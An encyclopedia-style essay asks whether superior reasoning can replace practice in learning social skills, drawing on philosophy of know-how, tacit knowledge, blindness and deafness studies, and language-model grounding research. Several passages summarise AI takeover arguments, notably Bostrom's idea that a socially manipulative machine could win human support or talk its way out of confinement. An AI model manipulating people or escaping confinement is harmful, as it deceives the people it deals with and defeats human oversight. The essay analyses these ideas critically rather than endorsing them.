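# Whether intelligence can replace practice in learning practical and social skills

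## The claim and what would test it

Writers on artificial intelligence disagree about how far reasoning ability can replace practice in skills that people ordinarily learn by doing, such as persuading a stranger, sensing the mood of a meeting or playing an instrument. Some argue that a machine could master these skills from books and reflection, with little or no trial and error, if it reasoned far better than any person. Critics answer that clever people are often awkward in company and that nobody learns to swim from a manual. The question matters for AI safety because several accounts of how a machine might gain power over people depend on its ability to manipulate them.

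Much of the argument depends on what "intelligence" means. In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), mocked people who say that success takes more than intelligence, as though charisma came from some organ other than the brain. He and his colleague Nate Soares make the same point in *Isn't intelligence overrated?*, on the website of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They agree with the critics that many of the most successful people are politicians, executives and pop stars, and that nerds do not run the world. But by intelligence they mean what "separates humans from mice", which includes the ability to move a crowd to tears with a speech as well as the engineering that put people on the moon. MIRI's *The Problem* describes the goal of the leading AI companies just as broadly, from theoretical physics to "deftly navigating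 social environments".

The philosopher Nick Bostrom included social skill in a list of strategic powers in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, gives six: improving one's own intelligence, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. A machine strong in social manipulation could win human support or talk its way out of confinement. Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilization.

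In a recent reply, *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel recounts a conversation in which he defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel concedes the point and adds that, by that definition, nobody was ever more intelligent than Stalin. Patel had in effect defined intelligence as power. He argues that power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get large numbers of people to collaborate, and that a president has these because hundreds of millions of people regard the government as legitimate.

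### Two definitions of intelligence

The word "intelligence" is used for two different properties. Narrow intelligence is the general ability to reason and learn, which varies between people. IQ tests measure it, and psychologists call it *g*. Broad intelligence is everything the human brain can do that a mouse brain cannot, including charisma and dexterity. Yudkowsky and Soares give a more abstract version of the broad definition in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, also on their book's website. They define an intelligence as anything that predicts the world and steers it towards some outcome, regardless of how it works inside. A negotiator fits this definition because she predicts how the other side will take an offer and steers towards a deal.

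The broad definition of intelligence includes social skill, so a superintelligence would have social skill by definition, but this doesn't explain how a machine would acquire it. A newborn child already has most of what separates a human brain from a mouse brain, yet it needs years of dealing with people before it can hold a conversation. The two species differ largely in what they can learn, and the dispute is about whether that learning requires practice.

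The ambiguity leads to mistakes when someone changes definitions halfway through an argument. Developers judge much of their progress by mathematics and programming, which are close to narrow intelligence. A reader might infer from such scores that a superintelligence is near, and then infer from the broad definition that it will be charming. The second inference doesn't follow, because the scores didn't measure charm. Critics can make the same mistake in reverse. The awkward professor shows that a person can have narrow intelligence without social skill, but this doesn't refute a claim about machines that match everything the brain does. Bostrom wrote that if we learned that an AI had an IQ of 6,455, we would have no idea what it could do, since it might only have some special trick for answering test questions.

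Patel's example is a good argument against measuring ability by results. A head of state gets things done through the office, and the same person in a provincial law firm would get far less done. Patel also cites Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, though a country with many people like him built an empire. Katja Grace makes a similar point in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), comparing a Stone Age genius who struggles all day for a pot of water with an average American today who can order drinks from across the oceans. Both arguments show that a person's power is poor evidence of social competence, which here means getting on with, understanding and influencing people in live interaction. Neither shows that dealing with people takes no intelligence. Stalin was not born to his office, and winning it presumably took some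 skill with people.

### Knowledge, practice and feedback

Learning to drive a car with a manual gearbox shows the difference between knowing a rule and being able to follow it. An instructor can state the rule for pulling away in one sentence: let the clutch pedal up slowly and press the accelerator as the clutch begins to grip. Knowledge that can be stated like this is declarative. A pupil who can recite the rule will still stall the car because she lacks procedural knowledge, the ability to carry out the task, whether or not she can explain how. Experienced drivers have this ability, and part of it is tacit, meaning that nobody has put it into words or that nobody can. They feel through the foot when the clutch begins to grip, but few could describe the feeling in a way that would help her. She acquires procedural knowledge through practice, which means attempting the task herself with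 results she can observe, and through feedback, which is information about how well each attempt went. A clutch gives excellent feedback because the car either moves or stalls within a second or so.

A better book could hold tacit knowledge that has merely gone unrecorded, and a very sharp reader might reconstruct it from hints, but reading will not supply knowledge that cannot be put into words. Grace lists several ways people draw on their society's knowledge other than through text, including copying habits and customs, learning directly from one another, and using objects that embody know-how. A factory owner, for example, benefits from the thinking of those who built the factory, even if that thinking is not explicitly available anywhere. She expects AI systems to have access to such sources too if people give them the same opportunities, and her best guess is that they would extract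 information from humanity's stock of knowledge more easily than humans do.

A learner gets worse feedback from people than from a car's clutch, because people can hide their reactions. A guest bored by a story may smile and ask for more, and a colleague who has stopped trusting someone may not show it for months. Yudkowsky and Soares remark that the behaviours that make a person charismatic are not necessarily under conscious control. If that is right, charismatic people can't reliably explain their own charisma, and what they write about it may leave out the behaviours that produce it.

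Adam Elkus's *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (2023), an essay in *The New Atlantis*, also centres on bad feedback. Elkus describes how Putin planned the invasion of Ukraine with a small circle of loyal men. Nobody had the power to contradict him, so informants, spies and senior officers each told the man above what he wanted to hear. Elkus argues that a planner cut off from the action is unlikely to find out that others are misleading him. This is a good argument that reasoning needs true reports, but a weaker one about intelligence, because one failed invasion doesn't show how a much better reasoner would have treated the same reports. Such a reasoner might have distrusted them. Elkus grants that his objections do not decisively refute stories of machine takeover.

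Social competence also differs from the ability to answer questions about people. Psychologists use the term theory of mind for the ability to work out what others believe, including false beliefs, and what they want or feel. A person may do this well on a written test, with time to think, and still freeze when a conversation turns hostile.

### How a language model is trained

Whether a language model has practised anything depends on the stage of training. In pre-training, the model learns to predict what comes next in a vast body of text. It assigns a probability to each possible continuation, and the training procedure scores it by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual one. Yudkowsky and Soares explain the logarithm with an example in which one outcome has an 80% chance and the other 20%. If the score were simply the probability placed on the actual outcome, a model that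 always put 100% on the more likely outcome would average 0.8, while one that gave the true probabilities would average only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 (they print 0.64, which omits the second term). This would reward overconfidence. With the logarithm, putting 100% on an outcome that fails to occur carries an unlimited penalty, and giving the true probabilities produces the best average score.

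Pre-training therefore involves a kind of practice, with a correction after every guess. But the model practises predicting what people say, and the people in the text never respond to anything it does. A salesman benefits from knowing what a customer is likely to say next, but he may still not know what he could say to change the customer's mind.

In post-training, developers train the model further on example replies, on human ratings of its own replies, or on the results of tasks, such as whether a program runs. Often a reward model, a second model that predicts how well a reply will do, replaces the human rater. At this stage the model does make attempts and get feedback on them, but the attempt is usually a written answer, and a high rating shows that someone liked the answer, not that it changed what anyone believed or did. If a developer instead trained a model on the outcomes of real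 negotiations and it then negotiated well, its success would not be evidence that reading is enough.

### Four claims

With these terms in hand, the dispute divides into four claims:

1. The possibility claim: a machine could have social skill at the human level or above it.
2. The by-product claim: strong abstract reasoning brings social skill with it automatically.
3. The no-practice claim: a system can acquire social skill from text and reasoning alone.
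4. The less-practice claim: intelligence greatly reduces the practice that a learner needs.

The possibility claim has wide support. The remark about kidneys supports only this claim. Brains produce charisma and are physical systems, so another physical system could presumably produce it too. Patel agrees, and writes that a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives Trump has. Evidence against the claim would be that some part of social skill requires a living body, or that machines remain worse than ordinary people at live interaction however developers train them. A machine might also fail because people don't trust it. Grace stresses that humans can withhold trust, rights and positions from AI systems, whatever their abilities. An experimenter would need to separate lack of skill from lack of trust, for example by comparing people who know they are talking to a machine with people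 who don't.

Outright defenders of the by-product claim are harder to find. Bostrom comes close. He allows that an early AI might resemble a nerd, strong in programming and weak with people, but holds that a system good enough at AI research could build itself whatever other skills it lacked, including empathy and political acumen. Building them might still take any amount of practice. Patel rejects the automatic link. He observes that physicists do not run the world, and he doubts that training AI systems on valuable tasks such as coding adds much to their power. Elkus goes further and says that being intelligent does not make us any better at getting what we want from people, and that overconfidence can make us worse. *Superintelligence 8* quotes a review of Bostrom's book by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who doubts the wider assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring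 a large gain in power. He argues that the much larger growth in brain size before humans appeared had no such effect, and that a supercomputer might be to us what an elephant is to a mouse.

One reader who replied to Patel on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that an AI could combine a great physicist's abstract understanding with a politician's feel for people if it trained on the right data. With that condition, the reader keeps the possibility claim but abandons the by-product claim, because the feel for people would come from its own training data. Evidence against the by-product claim would include a weak correlation between IQ and social competence, or successive AI models that improved at mathematics but not at live dealings with people. A strong correlation in humans could not show what reasoning achieves without practice, because nearly everyone who takes an IQ test has also had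 years of practice with other people.

The boldest version of the claim that intelligence can replace practice is in Yudkowsky's story *That Alien Message*, where people deduce the psychology of distant aliens from signals and plan how to persuade them before sending any reply. Yudkowsky and Soares are more cautious when they discuss prediction. They write that predicting the physical world often requires designing experiments, carrying them out and observing the results. Predicting people presumably requires at least as much experiment as predicting magnets. Patel takes the opposite view to the claim, and has compared teaching an AI by written instructions to teaching the saxophone to a series of pupils who may only read notes on how the last one failed. The claim would be weakened if a system with every relevant book and ample time to think still handled real people badly, then improved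 quickly after a modest number of attempts with feedback. It would be strengthened if such a system matched practised people at its first attempt. Anyone running that test would need to know how the system was trained, because post-training may already have supplied the practice. Even a system that succeeded would still depend on other people's practice, because books on negotiation record what people learned by negotiating.

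The less-practice claim can be true even if the by-product and no-practice claims are both false. The disagreement is over how much practice intelligence can replace. Suppose an average trainee needs 100 role-played complaints to reach a set standard in calming customers. If a trainee with a very high IQ needs 90, intelligence has helped a little, and if she needs five, it has replaced most of the practice. The experiment must also distinguish a head start from faster learning, since a clever trainee may begin ahead and then gain no more per attempt than anyone else. Tests of machines must count attempts rather than days, because thousands of copies of a model could hold conversations at the same time and pool what they learned. A skill that appeared within a week might rest on more practice than any person gets in a lifetime.

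The choice of task also matters. In the LessWrong discussion *slightly super persuasion will do*, one commenter doubts how much researchers can learn from r/changemyview, a forum where people invite others to change their minds. Its members may expect reasoned debate and careful analogies, which the commenter considers separate from raw persuasion. Another commenter says the persuasive abilities of language models feel quite different from whatever Charles Manson used to build a cult. A written debate lasting a few minutes can test whether a machine argues well, but testing whether it could gain and keep a following would require repeated dealings with the same people, who would be free to leave.

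## What words can carry about skills and experiences one lacks

The no-practice claim assumes that the written record holds most of what a socially skilled person knows, in a form that a good enough reader could use. Philosophers have argued since the 1940s about whether knowing how to do something consists of knowing facts and, if so, whether one person could tell those facts to another. Psychologists and sociologists have studied people who know a subject almost entirely through language, such as people born blind who know what a rhinoceros looks like.

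### Ryle's regress

In *The Concept of Mind*, the philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1949) attacked what he called the intellectualist legend, the view that anyone who acts intelligently first considers a rule and then carries it out. On this view, a chef recites the recipe to himself before he cooks. Ryle objected that people do many things well by rules nobody has stated. A wit cannot give the recipe for his jokes, and Ryle thought the same was true of tactful manners. Where rules do exist, the skill usually came first. Aristotle drew the rules of reasoning from arguments people already knew how to conduct, and Izaak Walton could write maxims for anglers because he had watched himself and others fish well and badly.

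Ryle's main argument is a regress. A person can consider a rule sensibly or stupidly. A man who sees a swimmer in trouble knows thousands of maxims, including cooking recipes, and has to think of a relevant one. If acting intelligently always meant consulting a rule first, he would need another rule for choosing that rule, and another for choosing the next, and he would never act. Applying a maxim raises the same problem, because a maxim is general and cannot cover every detail of his situation. Ryle's example is a soldier who endorses all of Clausewitz's principles of strategy but is still not a competent general.

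The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* sets out one version of the argument as three premises:

1. Anyone who performs an action uses knowledge of how to perform it.
2. Knowing how to perform an action consists in knowing some fact.
3. Using one's knowledge of a fact requires contemplating that fact.

If using know-how required contemplating a fact, then contemplating that fact, which is also an action, would require contemplating another fact, and so on without end. Defenders of the view that skill is knowledge of facts usually deny that people must contemplate a fact to use it. The philosopher Carl Ginet pointed out that someone leaving a room uses her knowledge that turning the knob and pushing will open the door, without putting the thought to herself. This reply seems right. The regress refutes the idea that people consult a rule before every act, but it doesn't show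 that skill is something other than knowledge of facts.

The regress argument also concerns how people use a skill, and leaves open how they acquire one. Somebody with good judgement about which maxim fits which case could take new maxims from a book and use them well. The argument does establish that a reader needs some know-how before reading can help. Ryle made the point with a puzzle adapted from Lewis Carroll. A student accepts the premises of an argument and understands the conclusion, but doesn't see that the conclusion follows. His teacher tells him that if the premises are true, then the conclusion is true. He accepts this as another premise, but still doesn't see that the conclusion follows. No further sentence will help him, because he lacks the ability to draw the inference.

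A language model is evidently past this stage, since it draws inferences from what it reads. Advice about people is harder to apply because so much of it conflicts. A manager who has learned that she should be frank and that she should let people save face still has to decide which advice applies to a particular employee. Ryle's argument can't settle whether a reader with superhuman reasoning would decide this well or would lack the judgement that experienced managers have.

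Ryle also claimed that a teacher can convey a fact all at once but can instill a skill only gradually. This bears directly on whether intelligence can replace practice, but it's an observation about human pupils, and his regress argument doesn't support it.

### A fact known in a practical way

In 2001 the philosophers Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson used an argument from grammar to revive the view that Ryle had attacked. "Hannah knows where to find a bicycle" reports that Hannah knows a fact about where she could find one. They held that "Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle" works in the same way, and is true when there is some way of riding that Hannah knows to be a way for her to ride.

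Stanley and Williamson recognised an obvious counterexample from swimming lessons. An instructor points at a swimmer and truthfully tells her pupil that he could swim like that. The pupil believes her, so he now knows that this way of swimming is a way for him to swim, but he would still drown in deep water.

Stanley and Williamson replied that the pupil knows the same fact as the swimmer but thinks of it differently. They draw on a familiar puzzle about belief. A man who sees himself in a mirror may believe that *that man's* trousers are on fire without realising that his own are. When he realises it, he arguably believes the same fact as before, but he thinks of it differently and reaches for water. Likewise, a swimmer grasps the fact about *w* under what they call a practical mode of presentation, whereas the pupil has only watched and pointed.

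Even if we accept it, this reply doesn't help someone who has only read the fact. On this view, he lacks the practical way of thinking, and the reply gives no way to get it except learning to swim. The philosopher Ephraim Glick raises a related objection in *Practical modes of presentation*. A carpenter at work can think of her movement as "this way of hammering", and a bystander can't. But perhaps she can think of it like that only because she already knows how to hammer. If so, the practical thought results from the skill and can't explain it.

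The two camps disagree less about what a pupil can learn from being told than their theories suggest. Mark can pass on his knowledge that Turin is in northern Italy by telling John, but if he tells John how he could swim, John still can't swim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how a defender of Stanley and Williamson can accept this. A witness to a murder knows a fact that the prosecutor cannot pass on by describing it, and facts grasped in a practical way might likewise be hard to pass on by telling. *Know How* (Stanley 2011) argues that it seems surprising that knowing a fact could give someone the ability to swim only because people think of such knowledge as detached contemplation. Even if that is right, the pupil must still come to know the fact in its practical form.

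Carlotta Pavese's version of the theory is more useful for judging what a book can teach. She compares a practical way of thinking to a computer program, which breaks a task down into operations the machine can already execute. On this account, written instructions confer a skill when they break it down into things the reader can already do. Yuri Cath describes a man named Charlie who knows almost nothing about light fittings, reads in a manual how to change a bulb, and then seems to know how to do it. Charlie can already do the gripping and twisting that the task requires. (Cath devised the case for another purpose. The rest of the manual is full of errors, and Charlie is lucky to have opened it at a sound page.) Social advice also varies in whether it relies on abilities the reader already has. Almost any speaker can follow "Repeat her name when she introduces herself", but "stop before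 she gets bored" requires an ability to notice boredom, which the reader may lack.

A case of amnesia suggests a similar division between telling and practice. Surgeons removed the hippocampus from both sides of a patient's brain to treat his epilepsy, and afterwards the patient, known as H.M., could not form new memories of facts or events. Researchers had him trace the outline of a star while seeing it only in a mirror, and he got better over ten trials. Some philosophers conclude that the brain stores skills separately from facts, but others, including Pavese, reply that H.M. could not begin a trial until somebody told him again what the task was. He needed words to know what to do, but he improved by doing it. The case is weak evidence about conversation, though, because it involves one patient doing a drawing task.

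### Knowledge that people do not put into words

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, argued that people can know more than they can tell. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) gives cycling and swimming as examples. He can say he knows how to ride a bicycle, but he can't tell how he keeps his balance. According to *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge*, he also thought that scientists rely on hunches and informed guesses that they can't state in formal terms.

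In the case of the bicycle, physics can supply what the cyclist leaves out. A rider who leans at an angle θ from the vertical while moving at speed *v* stays up, roughly, by steering along a curve of radius

*r* = *v*² / (*g* tan θ),

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. At 5 metres per second and a lean of 5 degrees, the radius is about 29 metres, and at half that speed it is about 7. Polanyi knew a rule of this sort and observed that nobody learns to ride by it. A cyclist can't measure the angle and work out the radius before she falls over.

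In his 2010 book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Harry Collins, a sociologist of science at Cardiff, classified the reasons knowledge goes untold. He calls knowledge relational when people could state it but don't, because of secrecy, habit or a failure to notice that the listener lacks it. Text could in principle supply all of this knowledge, although Collins had found in earlier work that laboratories did not get a new kind of laser working from published papers alone. A reader with access to millions of documents has an advantage here, because one writer may explain what another takes for granted.

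Somatic tacit knowledge is knowledge held in the body, such as how to balance on a bicycle. Collins argues that it stays tacit because of the limits of human bodies and brains. If people could calculate much faster, or fell much more slowly, they could ride by following a formula, as a machine can. Text could supply somatic knowledge to a reader equipped to use it, if somebody had worked out the rule and written it down. Nobody has written an equation that would let a reader produce warmth in a voice, so a machine that needed the rule would have to find it in recordings or by experiment.

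Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community. Balancing a bicycle takes somatic tacit knowledge, but riding it in traffic also requires knowing when to catch a driver's eye and how much room to claim, and these conventions vary from city to city and change over time. Collins holds that people acquire such knowledge, and keep it up to date, only by living in the society that has it. He doubts that anyone could write it out, or that a machine could have it without taking part in that society. Collective tacit knowledge matters most for social competence, because local custom determines how long a silence can last before it becomes rude and which jokes a group will allow.

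Language models cast some doubt on this part of Collins's scheme. Much of social life now takes place in writing, and the text used to train a model includes many jokes and the replies to them, without anyone stating the rule for when a joke is welcome. The model may have learned a good deal of collective knowledge from such examples, as a child does. But it learned customs only as they appeared in writing, and only as they stood when the text was collected.

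### Passing for an expert by talk

*Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge* (Collins, 2004) describes people who speak the language of a practice fluently but cannot carry it out. They learn the language through talk, without taking part in the practice itself. A sociologist who spends years among physicists may become fluent in this way, and scientists rely on the same kind of fluency when they discuss each other's specialities.

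To measure it, he and his colleagues adapted Alan Turing's imitation game. A judge who has some ability or experience types questions to two hidden people, one who shares it and one who pretends to, and tries to tell them apart. In *Experiments with interactional expertise*, colour-blind people posed as people with normal colour vision, and judges generally failed to pick them out. People without perfect pitch, the ability to name a musical note by ear, posed as people who had it, and judges generally caught them. Collins attributes the difference to exposure. A colour-blind person has spent a lifetime among people who talk about colour, but someone without perfect pitch has seldom spent long with those who have it. The perfect-pitch result also shows that not just anyone can pass the test.

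Collins (2016) qualifies these results in *Studies of Expertise and Experience* by holding that people acquire expertise through socialisation in expert communities. He counts speaking one's native language as an expertise, alongside gravitational-wave physics. In the classification he drew up with Robert Evans, someone who has read a field's technical papers but never talked with its specialists ranks below someone with interactional expertise, because the papers don't reveal which of them the specialists take seriously. If Collins is right, fluency requires no practice at the activity, but it does require years of conversation in which other people correct one's mistakes. A language model fits neither category well, because it has read far more informal talk than any sociologist could hear but took part in none of it during pre-training.

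Philosophers disputed whether understanding depends on having a body. Collins accepts that a community's language reflects the kind of bodies its members have, so that a species without legs would not talk about chairs as people do. But he denies that each member needs a typical body to learn the language. He cites Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks, who was blind from birth, had cerebral palsy and had never used her hands, yet spoke fluently about a world she knew largely from books that others read to her. The philosopher Evan Selinger replied that Madeleine still had a body, with sensations and a sense of up and down, so her case doesn't show what a mind without a body could learn.

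Rodrigo Ribeiro and Francisco Lima objected that Collins's theory undervalues practice. Collins and Evans defended the theory in *A thousand words is worth a picture* (2016), but in *Interactional Imogen* (2020) Collins concedes that the boundary is unclear in some cases. A manager who directs specialists without being able to do their work may be engaged in a practice of his own, and the same may be true of sports coaches and influential literary critics.

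The weakness of these experiments as evidence that intelligence can replace practice is that the judges asked about colour but never showed any. A colour-blind man who passed might still be unable to pick out the ripe tomatoes. Most colour-blind people also see some colours and could draw on that experience. A system that passed an equivalent test for negotiators could talk as negotiators do, but might still fail to get a good price. The gap between talking and doing may be smaller for social skills than for others, though, because some social tasks, such as negotiating by letter, consist entirely of words.

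### What people born blind know about appearance

Congenitally blind people are a stricter test than colour-blind people because they have never seen anything. In a 2019 study by Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny, blind and sighted adults ranked animals by size and height and sorted them by shape, skin texture and colour. The two groups agreed to a considerable extent on everything except colour. Their remaining disagreements were often over detail. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* gives the example that both groups judged elephants and rhinos larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted group judged bears larger than cows.

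Kim and her colleagues concluded that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. If they relied on remembering what others told them, they should know most about the features that sighted people find easiest to describe. Colour was the easiest to describe, yet blind people failed on it. Someone who knows that a bat is a flying mammal can infer that it has fur and wings without hearing one described, but its colour is much harder to infer.

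Molly Lewis, Martin Zettersten and Gary Lupyan replied that language may supply more information about appearance than Kim's team allowed. Animals that look alike tend to occur in similar sentences, even when no sentence mentions their looks. Lewis and her colleagues measured how similar animal names were in a statistical model of word use, and the results correlated with people's judgements of appearance. Kim's team answered that working out appearance from such patterns is itself a form of inference. The two explanations are compatible, and both support the claim that intelligence can replace practice, because they imply that a reader can learn facts that no writer stated.

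The British Psychological Society describes a later study in which Kim, Bedny and other colleagues asked 20 congenitally blind and 19 sighted adults for the common colours of 54 natural and manufactured objects, such as strawberries, stop signs and books. The participants also judged whether two objects of the same kind were likely to share a colour. Blind people gave the expected colour less often than sighted people did. But they reasoned about colour in much the same way, expecting two bananas or two stop signs to match more often than two cars, and they gave similar explanations. Language had taught them more about why objects have their colours than about which colours they have.

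Later studies found a similar pattern. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, a preregistered study from 2025, blind and sighted people shared substantial knowledge of objects and animals but differed in fine detail, especially about animals. Blind participants used silent gestures relatively less often than sighted ones for animals and for objects too large to handle, but not for things that people hold. In *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision*, blind and sighted people rated how similar two things are. Their ratings differed more for birds and mammals, such as a crow and a dove, than for places, such as a swamp and a bay. Sighted people in industrial societies rely heavily on appearance when they compare animals, while people who live closer to nature rely more on behaviour and ecology, so the difference was not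 necessarily a deficit.

However, blind people handle bananas, hear cows and spend their lives with sighted people who can answer their questions and correct them. They show how much a person can learn about a missing sense with the help of the other senses and ordinary conversation, but a system with only text would have less to learn from.

### Language and the understanding of false beliefs

Research on deafness examines the reverse question of what people learn about others when they can watch them but have little language. Psychologists often test this with a false-belief task. A character puts an object in one place and leaves, somebody else moves it, and the participant predicts where the character will look. To pass, the participant must set aside what she knows and reason from what the character believes.

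Deaf children of hearing parents often get little usable language in their early years, because they hear speech poorly and nobody at home signs. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* reviews studies in which such children were late to understand that people can hold false beliefs. They were late even on tasks that used as few words as possible, so trouble understanding the questions does not explain the delay. Their vocabulary predicted how well they did, and so did their grasp of sentences like "Ana thinks that the ball is in the box", in which one clause reports what someone believes.

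Deaf children who met in new schools in Nicaragua from the late 1970s created a sign language, which later arrivals enriched. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas reported in 2009 that adults who had learned an early form of the language as children used few signs for mental states and tended to fail a false-belief task that used minimal language. Over the next two years, signers whose language developed also improved on the task. Everyone in the study had lived among other people for decades, so Pyers and Senghas concluded that learning language contributes something that social experience alone does not.

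Gagne and Coppola (2017), in *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, tested Nicaraguan deaf adults with even less language. These homesigners had never learned a conventional language and communicated with their families through gestures of their own. The comparison groups were early signers of the new language and hearing people with little schooling. The homesigners did as well as both groups at working out what another person sees, but a lifetime of watching people had not taught them to pass false-belief tasks. The comparison groups did better on those tasks, though some of their members also failed.

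The evidence is less clear among people with more language. *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills*, a 2025 review, describes a study that gave deaf young adults advanced tasks involving sarcasm and double bluffs. Hearing participants did better, but neither the deaf participants' skill in sign language nor the age at which they learned it predicted performance, and a small group of native signers did no better than the other deaf participants. The review criticises the study's testing format, which probably relied on written language. Small samples are a problem throughout this literature because few adults lack a conventional language. Those in Nicaragua had also missed most of their schooling.

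Even with these reservations, the deaf studies weaken the assumption, behind much scepticism about book learning, that people understand others mainly by being around them. Someone watching Ana sees only where she goes, while a sentence can state what she thinks. A system trained on text has read an enormous number of such sentences, so it might be expected to do well on this part of social knowledge. However, the Nicaraguan signers learned their language by conversing, which is practice with feedback, and not from books. Understanding that Ana is mistaken also doesn't make anyone good at telling her so.

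### What models recover from text

Language models allow a more direct comparison, because developers know what kinds of data they learned from. In *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), Xu, Peng and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rate 4,442 English words on 18 scales, using the same instructions as human raters. Some scales covered emotion and abstract qualities, such as whether a word stands for something good or bad. Others measured how much people experience the thing through each of six senses, or through actions of the foot, hand, mouth and other parts of the body. They then calculated rank correlations between the models' ratings and the human averages, where 1 means that both put the words in the same order and 0 means no relation.

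| Scale | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion, salience and mental visualisation (median) | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Senses and movement (median) | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| How easy the thing is to imagine | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| Experience through sight | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Experience through foot and leg | 0.38 | 0.58 |

Both models exceeded 0.90 on whether a word stands for something good or bad. On most of the emotional and salience scales, a single run of either model agreed with an individual person about as well as two people agreed with each other. GPT-4 also reached this level of agreement for sight, touch, taste, inner bodily sensation and actions of the hand and arm. Neither model reached it on the other scales for the senses and movement.

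GPT-4 was trained on images as well as text. Xu and colleagues found that it improved most over GPT-3.5 on the scales that human ratings link most closely to sight (a correlation of 0.77 across the 18 scales). They take this as a sign that adding one sense helps with related ones. The inference is tentative because the models also differed in other ways that OpenAI did not disclose. Both sets of human ratings were published before the models were trained, so the training text may have included some of them.

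These models are now old, but newer ones still differ from people in related ways. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) ran 21 frontier and open models through two cognitive science experiments in which people list the properties that a concept brings to mind. People describe even abstract nouns partly through bodily, emotional and social experience, and the models' lists differed from theirs greatly and consistently. The study also examined Google's Gemma models with sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into simpler features, and found features related to bodily, internal and social experience. The models may therefore hold some of this information without using it as people do. A rating task specifies which property to consider, whereas listing properties requires deciding which ones matter. That difference might explain why models look more human in Xu's study, although nobody has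 compared the two methods on the same models.

Text evidently holds some information about perception. *The Grounding Gap* cites work by Mostafa Abdou and colleagues, who found that models trained only on text recover part of the structure of perceived colour, such as which shades people see as close. This finding is hard to reconcile with the strongest conclusions people draw from Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's thought experiment about an octopus that learns English by eavesdropping on an undersea cable. But a model that places orange between red and yellow may still be unable to recognise an orange.

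### Which parts of social skill text could teach

Language conveys relations and reasons well. Blind adults have learned from it that stop signs share a colour for a purpose, it seems to have helped Nicaraguan signers reason about mistaken beliefs, and language models trained on it closely match human judgements of good and bad. Much of what a diplomat or a therapist knows is of this kind. A reader can learn from novels and memoirs why a proud man refuses help, or what a widow may hear in a careless remark. A machine can read far more than any human, so it could know more such things than any one person does.

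Language conveys arbitrary details badly when writers have no reason to mention them, and it conveys bodily control even less well. In live conversation, a speaker has to hear when someone says "fine" without meaning it, and then pause for the right fraction of a second before answering. Existing descriptions of these cues are too coarse to work from. Recordings could fill part of the gap, as images seem to have done for GPT-4, but a system that learned from them would no longer be relying on text and reasoning alone. Written exchanges avoid the problem of voice and timing, so the claim that intelligence can replace practice is most plausible for persuasion by letter or text message. Even there, a system would have to judge which of the many things it knows about people apply to a stranger it has read nothing about.

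## Formal limits on learning from text and observation

Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*, trace the question of what a learner can get from text alone to E. Mark Gold. He showed in 1967 that a learner who sees an endless stream of grammatical sentences, but never learns which sentences are ungrammatical, cannot in general be sure of finding the right grammar. Gold's result doesn't prevent language models from writing grammatical prose, because they only have to estimate how probable each string of words is, which is easier than identifying the grammar exactly. Later proofs and arguments about the limits of text also concern precisely defined tasks, so each has to be checked for whether its task resembles dealing with people.

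### The eavesdropping octopus

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) argue that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. They define form as anything observable, such as marks on a page or movements of the mouth, and meaning as the relation between those forms and something outside language, especially what a speaker is trying to get across.

In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages by telegraph. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the undersea cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks how B's attempt went. The octopus doesn't know what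 a coconut or a rope is, so it sends "Cool idea, great job!", which B often said after similar messages, and A may well believe it. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only a couple of sticks and begs for help making a weapon, but the octopus can't tell her anything useful.

On Bender and Koller's account, the octopus is best at small talk, because small talk has a mainly social function and need not connect to facts about the islands. Influencing A is harder than keeping her company. To talk her into building a raft, for example, the octopus would need to know what she fears about the sea and whether the raft would float.

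Dutch-speaking children who choose to watch German television don't learn German from it. English-learning infants picked up the sound distinctions of Mandarin from brief sessions with a Mandarin speaker, but not from Mandarin television or radio. Children evidently need interaction to learn a language, but language models get most of their fluency without any.

Bender and Koller deny that more text would help. They argue that people always have new things to say, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. This is a weak point in the argument, because a learner that generalises can answer messages it has never seen. In 2019 they put the bear problem to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, which generated "You're not going to get away with this!" Current models give sensible advice, but they aren't a clean test of the argument because most have also learned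 from images and human ratings.

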